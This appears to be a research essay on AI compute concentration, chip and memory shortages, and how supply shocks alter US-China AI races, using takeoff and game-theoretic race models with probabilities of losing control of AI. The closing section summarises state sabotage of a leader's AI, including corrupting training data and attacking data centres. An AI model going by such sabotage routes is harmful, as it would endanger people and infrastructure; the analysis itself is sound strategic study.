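Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each laboratory uses, whether it owns the chips or rents them. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

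The next table shows the result of pooling two thirds of China's compute, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The lowest total comes from Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*, and the other two come from ChinaTalk.

| Chinese compute counted | Total | Two thirds of it | American laboratories with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, by the lowest count | 1.2 million H100e | 0.8 million | SpaceXAI |
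| Chips inside China, including smuggled ones | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | SpaceXAI and Meta, with Anthropic about level |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 1.9 million | All five, OpenAI only narrowly |

Pooling chips would help China less now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that OpenAI's computing power will grow about fourfold again in 2026, to roughly 7 million H100e. Chinese chipmakers should add about 1.1 million, bringing China's total to 3.9 million. Even a project using every chip available to Chinese firms would then have only a little over half as much compute as OpenAI. Smuggling in 2026 would raise China's total, but probably not by the roughly three million H100e needed to match OpenAI.

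A Chinese national project could use all of its compute for research, though, while OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers. The project would have to work with a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips at many sites, since even Huawei's Horinger site has only the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Researchers could spread experiments across such sites much more easily than one large training run.

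Pooling compute helps China catch up only while American firms stay separate, and the United States could pool its compute too. The five American laboratories together used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone.

### Contracts and cash in the memory shortage

The memory shortage that began in late 2025 came from rising demand, not an embargo, but it shows who keeps getting supplies when they are scarce. Data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. OpenAI alone reportedly made agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, about 40% of world output.

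Memory makers used to sell mostly through quarterly or annual deals, but now sign contracts lasting up to five years (The Star, *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales*, 2026). Buyers must pay part of the price in advance and accept a minimum price, which excludes firms without much cash. According to TrendForce's *Memory LTA Outlook* (2026), North American cloud companies get priority over Chinese firms and consumer brands. TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026) reports that such contracts will cover 60 to 70% of Samsung's future capacity.

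Memory makers gained the most. Samsung's operating profit for April to June 2026 was $62 billion, more than 19 times the figure a year earlier (Kim, 2026, *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit*). Even though it belongs to a company that makes memory, Samsung's phone, television and appliance division made a loss in the same quarter, partly because components had become more expensive.

Li (2026) reports in *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* that makers of cheap phones and computers lost ground to premium brands. Small buyers did even worse. According to an industry report cited by Tom's Hardware, about 100 large customers kept their priority while more than 190,000 smaller firms competed for the rest, at prices that could change within the hour.

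A firm with enough cash can also increase its share of compute by renting chips that competitors already have, even if no new chips are made. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to pay its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI) up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2.

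Epoch AI gives an example in which two firms start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% after five years. Concentration among American developers could therefore rise a great deal without any embargo.

Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. A firm that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia. Google owns about five million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, and almost four million of that comes from chips it designed itself. But TSMC makes Google's chips too, and they also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An in-house design therefore helps in a shortage of Nvidia chips, but much less in a shortage of wafers or memory.

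### The Chinese chip shortage

In China the government has helped decide who gets chips. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from late 2025 that officials were directing SMIC's limited output towards Huawei. Beijing had also reportedly told state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips, which increased demand for SMIC's factories. MetaX, a smaller chip designer, resorted to linking several chips made with older technology.

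Huawei gained customers as a result. Its Ascend 910C had sold out in China by August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Deng (2026) predicts in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, will dominate sales of AI server chips.

AI developers and their customers bore much of the burden. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 because it was short of chips, according to an article on the digital newsstand Magzter. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that by April 2026 major Chinese developers and cloud companies were slowing services, limiting access and raising prices. Alibaba's cloud division raised prices for AI computing by 5 to 34%, and Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, charged up to twice as much as before for access to its models.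 CnTechPost's *Surging AI demand forces Tencent Cloud to increase computing service fees* (2026) notes that Tencent's existing customers kept their old prices until renewal, so contracts protected buyers here too.

Despite the shortage, startups were still developing frontier models in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. But Moonshot depended on overseas compute, which the November 2026 rule on rented chips now threatens. Larger companies are also turning to domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of that to Chinese chips, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are investing more in their own chips. SMIC can't expand production as fast as these companies can shift their budgets, so smaller developers will probably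 find domestic chips harder to buy in 2027.

Money also matters further up the supply chain. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend $14.9 billion a year by 2030 on substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*). Few Chinese startups could match that. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

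These reports show who had to ration and who had priority. Compute concentration among Chinese developers likely increased, but the reports do not include each firm's share of compute before and after the shortage, so the increase is unmeasured.

### Calculating the change in concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers, measures how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

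HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and 1,000 when ten firms have equal shares. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

Suppose two large firms each get 20 of every 100 new chips under long-term contracts, and six smaller firms without contracts get ten each. The index is 2 × 20² + 6 × 10² = 1,400. A shock then halves the supply, and the chipmakers honour their contracts. The large firms still get 20 chips each, and the six small firms share the remaining ten, five sixths fewer than before. Each large firm now has 40% of the new chips and each small firm 3.3%, so the index rises to 2 × 40² + 6 × 3.33², or about 3,267.

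The chips that firms have already installed soften the effect. The last column of the table assumes that these chips start in the same proportions and would have tripled in a year without the shock, which is about how fast the world's stock grows.

| Case | HHI of new chips | HHI of installed chips after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Half the supply lost, everyone cut equally | 1,400 | 1,400 |
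| Half lost, contracts honoured | 3,267 | 2,067 |
| Half lost, including every chip under contract | 1,667 | 1,267 |

In the last row, the shock destroys the factories that were to supply the large firms. Those firms get no new chips, so the installed stock becomes less concentrated. A contract protects a firm from other buyers, but it gives little protection if the supplier's factory is destroyed, as might happen in a war over Taiwan.

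The index also doesn't measure where firms are based or whether they secretly coordinate. It would be the same whether the two large firms were American or Chinese, and it would not change if a government secretly directed six firms to work as one project.

### When a government might pool compute

A government can intervene after a shock without owning anything. It can move some orders ahead of others, as Chinese officials reportedly did at SMIC. It can direct several firms' chips to one project while the firms stay private. Taking over the project itself is the most drastic option.

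Pooling makes most sense when each domestic project is too small to compete but their combined compute is large enough. China met that condition at the end of 2025 if rented chips count, but probably won't at the end of 2026. A shock can increase the pressure to pool while making pooling less likely to work. If China lost all its rented chips, pooling two thirds of its remaining compute would yield 1.2 million H100e instead of 1.9 million. Pooling also disrupts useful services immediately for an uncertain later gain, so the government would have to believe that AI could soon be decisive.

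One reason to expect shortages to concentrate compute in fewer firms is that competing laboratories repeat one another's experiments, which wastes more when chips are scarce. Competitors have also cooperated in emergencies before, as when American rubber companies pooled their patents in wartime. And China's political system lets its leaders move resources quickly once they decide that a sector is strategic.

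But pooling chips means taking them from existing uses, so cloud customers would lose services and developers would lose the revenue that pays for more chips. A single project may also choose the wrong method, whereas several firms would try different ones. The AI Futures Project warns that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a secure military base. A government can get part of the benefit, with much smaller drawbacks, by giving its favoured firm priority, so priority seems more likely than a takeover in all but the most severe shocks.

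### What China and the United States have done so far

China's plans often mention pooling compute, but usually in the sense of sharing it. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for a national network that sends computing jobs to underused data centres, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan also proposes exploring very large AI clusters and artificial general intelligence, which would suit a national project better than the network would.

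Other details suggest that China is not consolidating compute in fewer firms. A member of a Chinese standards group told China Daily (2026) that on the national network, training large models "can wait in line" behind urgent uses such as remote surgery. The industry ministry wants "computing power banks" for small and medium-sized companies, according to The Manila Times' *MIIT launches plan to boost computing power for SMEs, drive intelligent transformation* (2026). The five-year plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners on state-funded projects. In early December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were still setting separate chip budgets. China has not openly begun the consolidation that the AI Futures Project expected for 2026.

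The network could still make later consolidation easier. Once officials can see which data centres have spare chips and send work to them, they could use the same system to give one developer priority.

There is even less sign of the government pooling compute in the United States. Washington's interventions in 2026 limited who could buy American chips and use certain models, but American firms kept control of their own compute. Some of the domestic pressure on the government comes from industries that compete with AI firms for memory. In June, trade associations for carmakers, telecoms companies and makers of medical devices asked the Trump administration to deal with the memory shortage, which they blamed on demand from AI data centres.

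Pooling would be simpler to organise in the United States in one respect, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. But those companies could resist it more effectively than Chinese firms, and they might concentrate compute further without being asked. For example, Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, an ordinary commercial contract, moved about half as much computing power as SpaceXAI had used in December 2025.

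## Whether a lead grows or closes during a takeoff

A shock that moves a few percent of the world's compute from one country to another could stop mattering within a year or permanently decide who leads. Much depends on whether the leader's progress builds on itself faster than rivals can copy it.

### How a small difference can compound

Economies have mostly grown exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate and one starts eight times as large, it stays eight times as large. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines what might change once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

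Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so it doubles when the economy doubles.

Suppose k is 0.02 and two economies start at 1.2 and 1.0. After 40 periods, kY₀t is 0.96 for the larger economy, which has grown to 1.2 / 0.04 = 30, and 0.8 for the smaller one, which has grown to 1.0 / 0.2 = 5. The larger economy started 20% ahead and is now six times the size of the smaller one. The table also shows what happens if the larger economy loses a quarter of its size.

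| Economy | Start | After 20 periods | After 40 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 1.2 | 2.31 | 30 |
| Smaller | 1.0 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Larger, after losing 25% at the start | 0.9 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| Larger, after losing 25% in period 20 | 1.2 | 1.73 | 5.6 |

A 25% loss at the start reverses the order (3.2 against 5). The same loss in period 20 leaves the larger economy just ahead, because its advantage has grown by then. In this example, the loss changes who leads only if it comes before about period 17.

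Without any loss, the smaller economy always reaches a given size 8.3 periods after the larger one, so the lead measured in time stays constant. But the larger economy grows far more in 8.3 periods at the end than at the start, so the gap in size widens. Similarly, a country could stay six months behind in AI throughout a takeoff while the gap in what its AI can do grows much larger.

The equation can't hold for long, because it makes the larger economy infinite in period 42. It also leaves out trade and copying. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much.

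### Trade, bottlenecks and diminishing returns

Countries that trade grow partly on each other's output, so under Davidson's assumptions the largest trading bloc would pull ahead, not necessarily the largest country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it went alone before producing more than half, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It could pass half if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought suggests that a comparable shift could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for a coalition to extend today's chip controls and shut out authoritarian countries.

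Even a dominant country would lose a lot by cutting off trade. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more chips. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The countries' ranking would stay the same, but gradual separation looks more plausible because it avoids the initial fall in output.

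Shared bottlenecks also limit how much a leader gains from better AI. The AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in top-quality research talent and found that progress sped up only 25-fold, because the extra researchers would still have to wait for compute. A leader with far better AI researchers than its rival would still need chips from the same few factories.

Research can also run into diminishing returns. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) examines whether AI systems could keep accelerating research just by getting better at choosing experiments. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time, as Davidson's equation assumes. Growing compute adds to progress in either case, so a leader that kept its chip supply could still pull away.

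### Copying and theft

Rivals can learn much from what a leader publishes or sells. When OpenAI announced o1, it included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per answer, and Forethought argues that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Published papers and distillation also help rivals, and developers hire one another's researchers. Gan shows that no laboratory can get ahead if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. In practice, laboratories release their work later and leave things out. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the longer a firm uses a model internally before releasing it, the larger the lead it can build before a rival responds.

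Stealing a model's weights, or parameters, gives the thief the finished model, which closes the capability gap at once but doesn't change the compute gap. In the scenario AI 2027, China steals the weights of the leading American model but still stays three to six months behind through 2028, mainly because it has less compute.

### How far copying holds back a leader

In Gan's two-country model, the follower progresses each month through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying adds a fixed 10.6% of the capability gap between them each month, and at the start it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

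Copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows and nothing once it closes. A follower that relies mostly on copying also slows down when the leader does. To overtake the leader, the follower must be faster at its own research when the gap closes. The two countries would then have equally good models, so if they use compute equally well, the follower would need more research compute than the leader. A supply shock can therefore reverse the order only if it pushes the leader's research compute below the follower's for long enough.

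The next table shows a new calculation from Gan's equations. Both countries run at full speed, and the follower starts six months behind, just below the milestone at which the takeoff begins.

| Month of the takeoff | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6.0 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4.8 months |

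Copying shortens the lag by more than a month, but the capability gap grows to eleven times its size. Whether that counts as a growing lead depends on what the leader can do with a much better model in just under five months.

The 81% comes from the calibration, and nobody has measured it. It implies that the follower's own research is as slow as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. If it used that compute as well as the United States does, its own research would run at about 38% of the American pace at the same capability, and copying would supply roughly half of its progress. In Gan's variants closest to this case, once the leader stops, the follower catches up in 7.6 to 9.1 months, down from 12.

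The difference affects which policies preserve a lead. Suppose a follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. By Gan's simplified formula, cutting either the follower's own research or its copying by 10% adds about 0.6 months. If the follower needs only eight months, cutting its research still adds 0.6 months but cutting its copying adds only about 0.2, so chip controls would do more than secrecy to preserve the lead. Secrecy becomes more important if China depends on copying as much as Gan's main calibration assumes.

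### Does copying speed up with progress?

Gan assumes the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each month, however fast the leader moves. Davidson and some readers of the Forethought essay disagreed about whether that would be true.

One commenter argued that copying would stay slow. Engineers who take apart a foreign product work at human speed, so if AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, the product would be obsolete before anyone had reproduced it. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did the research, because few people would know the secrets. Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as invention, because a copier also has AI and starts with clues the inventor lacked.

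Davidson was imagining a copier with AI about as good as the leader's, while the commenter was imagining one with much worse AI or none. Davidson then estimated that in a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's, a six-month lead could amount to a millionfold difference in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). Davidson agreed that with a gap that large, copying could well be too slow. But if software progress then levelled off, rivals would soon have nearly equal AI, and they could still catch up if building the new factories and robots took years.

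The commenter's argument seems stronger if the takeoff is very fast and the leader keeps its best models to itself, while Davidson's seems stronger if the leader sells them. American companies would have good reason to sell, because the workers and factories that could make the most of their AI are mostly in other countries. The US government could forbid the sales, but those companies would then lose much of their revenue, and their customers could turn to Chinese competitors.

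### How takeoff models treat rivals and supply

Most quantitative models of takeoff can't represent a shock that hits some countries harder than others, because they include only one actor. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to go from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The model treats the world as one economy. So does Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), in which a single planner, aiming to benefit everyone, chooses how much to invest in chips and research. *GATE* makes rapid expansion more expensive, but it leaves strategic behaviour among AI firms and limits on chip manufacturing to later versions.

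The *AI Futures Model* follows the leading AI project, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still defines its coding milestone by what the leading company can do. A user could run the model twice, once with less compute, and compare the dates, but neither run would account for one project copying from the other.

*AI 2027* has several actors. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) divides the world's chips among American companies, China and the rest of the world, and China's share stays at about 12%. It examines wafers, packaging and memory separately but projects smooth growth for each, and no supplier fails. China's response in *AI 2027* is a judgement, not the output of a model. *AI 2040*, a 2026 successor from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its pause restrains both countries, unlike an embargo, which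 restrains only one.

| Model or scenario | Actors | Supply of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | The world as one economy | Grows with investment |
| *GATE* | The world under one planner | Costs more to expand quickly |
| AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model* | The leading project | Follows a projected path |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The frontier as a whole | Growth slows for everyone |
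| AI 2027, with Dean's forecast | Several firms and China | Grows smoothly |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | United States and China | Limited by agreement |
| Gan | A leader and a follower | Always grows, though it can grow more slowly for the follower |

Gan's model comes closest to representing an uneven shock. It includes two countries and copying, but it treats each country's compute as a single growing quantity, with no suppliers that could fail.

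### What an uneven shock adds to a model

To represent such a shock, a model has to track each actor's installed chips separately from its monthly deliveries:

installed chips next month = installed chips now − failures + deliveries

deliveries = planned deliveries × [1 − severity × exposure × (1 − substitution)]

Severity is the fraction of the affected supply that disappears. Exposure here is the fraction of an actor's deliveries that depends on that supply, and substitution is the fraction of its loss that the actor has replaced so far.

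Suppose two countries each have 100 units of compute and expect ten more every month. Then a supplier they share stops all deliveries. Country A, which relied on it for 80% of its new compute, now gets two units a month, and country B, which relied on it for 30%, gets seven. A then replaces its lost supply steadily over two years, while B replaces none.

| Time since the shock | Country A | Country B |
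|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 148 | 184 |
| 2 years | 244 | 268 |
| 3 years | 364 | 352 |

Country A loses more at first but passes country B after two years and eight months. An 18-month takeoff that began with the shock would be over by then, so A's recovery would come too late to help it.

The resulting compute goes into each country's research, and Gan's copying term links the two. A fuller model would also reallocate chips that one actor can no longer buy to other buyers, as happens when export controls block sales during a shortage. The formulas are simple, but nobody has good estimates of how quickly each country could replace each input. Good estimates would probably change the result more than a better equation would.

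### Before, during and after the takeoff

A country hit by a shock several years before a takeoff has time to recover. The AI Futures Project expected in 2025 that China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s under loosely enforced controls, or by the late 2030s under strict ones. Both dates would be too late for a takeoff in 2027 or 2028, but a takeoff in the 2030s would favour China. The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* similarly argues that in a fast takeoff, new factories and power plants would come too late to change where the chips are. That seems right for new factories, but governments can change who has access to existing chips much faster, as the November 2026 rule on rented chips may do.

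As the takeoff proceeds, each month of lost research means missing out on more capability, but the follower also has a larger gap to close. When both countries race at full speed in Gan's main calibration, the leader could stop its research completely at any point and stay ahead for at least 9.9 months. A six-month blockade would therefore not put the follower ahead even if it halted the leader's research, and in practice the leader would continue its research on chips it had already installed. The margin would be smaller against a follower that did more of its own research.

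After the takeoff, technology may approach its limits, and countries that are behind would then catch up. Forethought suggests a leader could make its advantage permanent before they do by claiming resources nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. To do this, the leader would first need enormous quantities of machines and materials. Davidson expects most manufacturing to stay outside the United States even if American companies lead in AI, so an embargo on factory equipment or minerals could hurt the leader more at this stage than an embargo on chips.

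## How a changed lead alters the pressure to race

A supply shock changes how fast each country can develop AI, and it may also change how fast each one wants to. A leader might slow down and take more care if its lead grows, but it might drop its precautions if a rival suddenly catches up. Researchers study these choices with game theory, working out each player's best choice given what it expects the others to do.

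### Why a close race is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model that much later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

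A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team does not mind who wins.

Suppose two teams know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower accepts defeat only if losing is worth at least as much, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

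s = Δ / e

If the gap is larger than e, the leader can take every safety precaution. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster. If a shock cuts its lead to 0.2, or puts the other team ahead by 0.2, the risk rises to 80%. In this model, the risk depends on how close the teams are and how much they fear each other's success, not on which team is ahead.

Sharing the winnings reduces that fear. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will donate part of its profits. Suppose the winner donates half, and all teams consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster instead of 50%.

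### Does it help to know a rival's position?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can be safer when teams know less about their capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that know nothing gain too little on average from cutting corners, but those that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to do it.

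*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Teams can also discover that they are far apart, in which case they compete less. The paper finds that publishing every team's capabilities raises the risk only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, publishing them makes everyone better off.

### Four situations in a race between two countries

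*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that might build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful work. Each country either races or pauses. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down, but it can still win.

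Four quantities determine what the countries do:

- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser benefits just as much) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both countries suffer it, whoever caused it.
- σ (sigma) is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The lower it is, the more reliably the more capable country wins.

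If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

A country that races while its rival pauses gains as much as 0.15 of extra capability would give it. The table shows the frontrunner's chances when σ is 0.1.

| Gap | Both make the same choice | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

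Roussel and colleagues find four situations:

- Preemption: both countries race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Trust: both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- Safe Harmony: both pause, because losing control would cost too much.

The next table is a new calculation from their formulas, with σ at 0.1 and a winner that takes everything.

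| Cost of losing control | No gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

Suppose the cost is 1 and a shock to the laggard widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.3. Both countries were racing before the shock, but the frontrunner now pauses because it will probably win anyway and can avoid the 15% risk. The laggard keeps racing because pausing would cut its chance of winning from 18% to 5%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 3%, since the only country still racing wins just 18% of the time. A shock to the frontrunner that narrowed the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 would have the opposite effect.

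At a cost of 2, a wider gap can also prevent an agreement to pause. Two equal countries could both pause if they trusted each other, because racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning by only about two thirds. At a gap of 0.3, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, because racing nearly quadruples its small chance of winning.

The gap is not measured in months or years. A gap of 0.3 is twice the advantage a country gets from racing while its rival pauses, but nobody knows how many months that represents, or whether the real American lead is closer to 0.1 or 0.3.

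Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would move both countries towards a pause. They cite expert warnings, the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers can show it is safe. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how much risk a government would accept to win. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

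### How the number of laboratories matters

Laboratories within a country also race each other. Gan models laboratories that get the whole benefit of arriving early but bear only part of the danger that their speed adds. The calibration assumes that three competing laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Laboratories | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
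|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A shortage that drove one of three laboratories out of the race could therefore slow the other two a great deal. The size of this effect depends on Gan's assumption, used in the table, that extra laboratories do not add danger in themselves. If each one adds a fixed amount, laboratories may spend less on research as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

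Restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less than restraint by all three. If one laboratory almost stops capability research, its rivals reduce their own only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three followed the same rule, it would fall to 6%. If the one laboratory makes a milder cut, to 10% of its compute, the chance falls only to 68%, and its rivals hardly slow down.

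Losing compute slows research just as a smaller research share does, so the milder case also describes a laboratory that loses four fifths of its research compute in a shock. That loss would make the race only slightly safer.

Gan's results are for laboratories that start level. In a new calculation that uses the same payoffs for two laboratories, a one-year lead weakens the leader's incentive to arrive a month earlier by about a third and strengthens the follower's by about a tenth. As in the two-country model, the lead does more to reduce the leader's incentive to race than the follower's.

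### When level firms slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race in which two firms can respond to each other by changing speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for progress to outpace safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

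- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), level firms do not keep to a safe pace.
- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, mutual racing and mutual restraint can both last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and unconditional racing cannot.

For example, if safety advances at half of top speed, α is 2 and β is 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

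Under the strategy of restraint, level firms pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of safety. If it is far ahead, they race, because during a long pause they would lose growth while their existing AI remained dangerous. When a shock separates the firms, the follower races to catch up. The leader may give up its lead and wait if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one numerical example, a leader whose rival will never slow down earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by waiting, so it races.

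Hidden progress makes restraint harder because it lets a firm build a lead before its rival can respond. If safety work advances at half the top speed of AI development and the rival sees new models six months late, the firm can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough.

Openness therefore helps here, but it was harmful in *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams in that older model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to a rival's later moves. Real laboratories can respond, but the delayed releases of some American models in 2026 may have kept Chinese developers from seeing how far ahead their rivals were.

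### Would a long lead buy time for safety?

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that the United States needs a lead of about two years. It could then use part of that lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months during a takeoff or by moving compute into safety research. With a lead of two months, it would have no room to slow down. Anthropic has since made a similar case for a lead of one to two years.

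Gan estimates that a follower starting six months behind needs about eight months to a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Even the present American lead might therefore survive one six-month delay, but probably not several. The leader also would not know exactly how close its rival was.

It is less clear that the leader would use the time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it does not limit the speed of development. A national lead over China does not stop American laboratories from racing one another. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of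 an AI Race*).

The laggard could also cut corners while the leader waits. The risk of about 3% in the two-country example assumes that the race ends when one country succeeds. As Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, so the true risk could be higher. A leader would have to finish safely and then persuade its rival not to finish carelessly, or prevent it from doing so. Situational Awareness proposes offering China shared benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for safety rules once an American victory is certain, but China might not wait that long.

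### Sabotage and attack before the gap becomes permanent

A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act against the leader while it still can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. A rival could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training data or tamper with chip factories. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Similarly, in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

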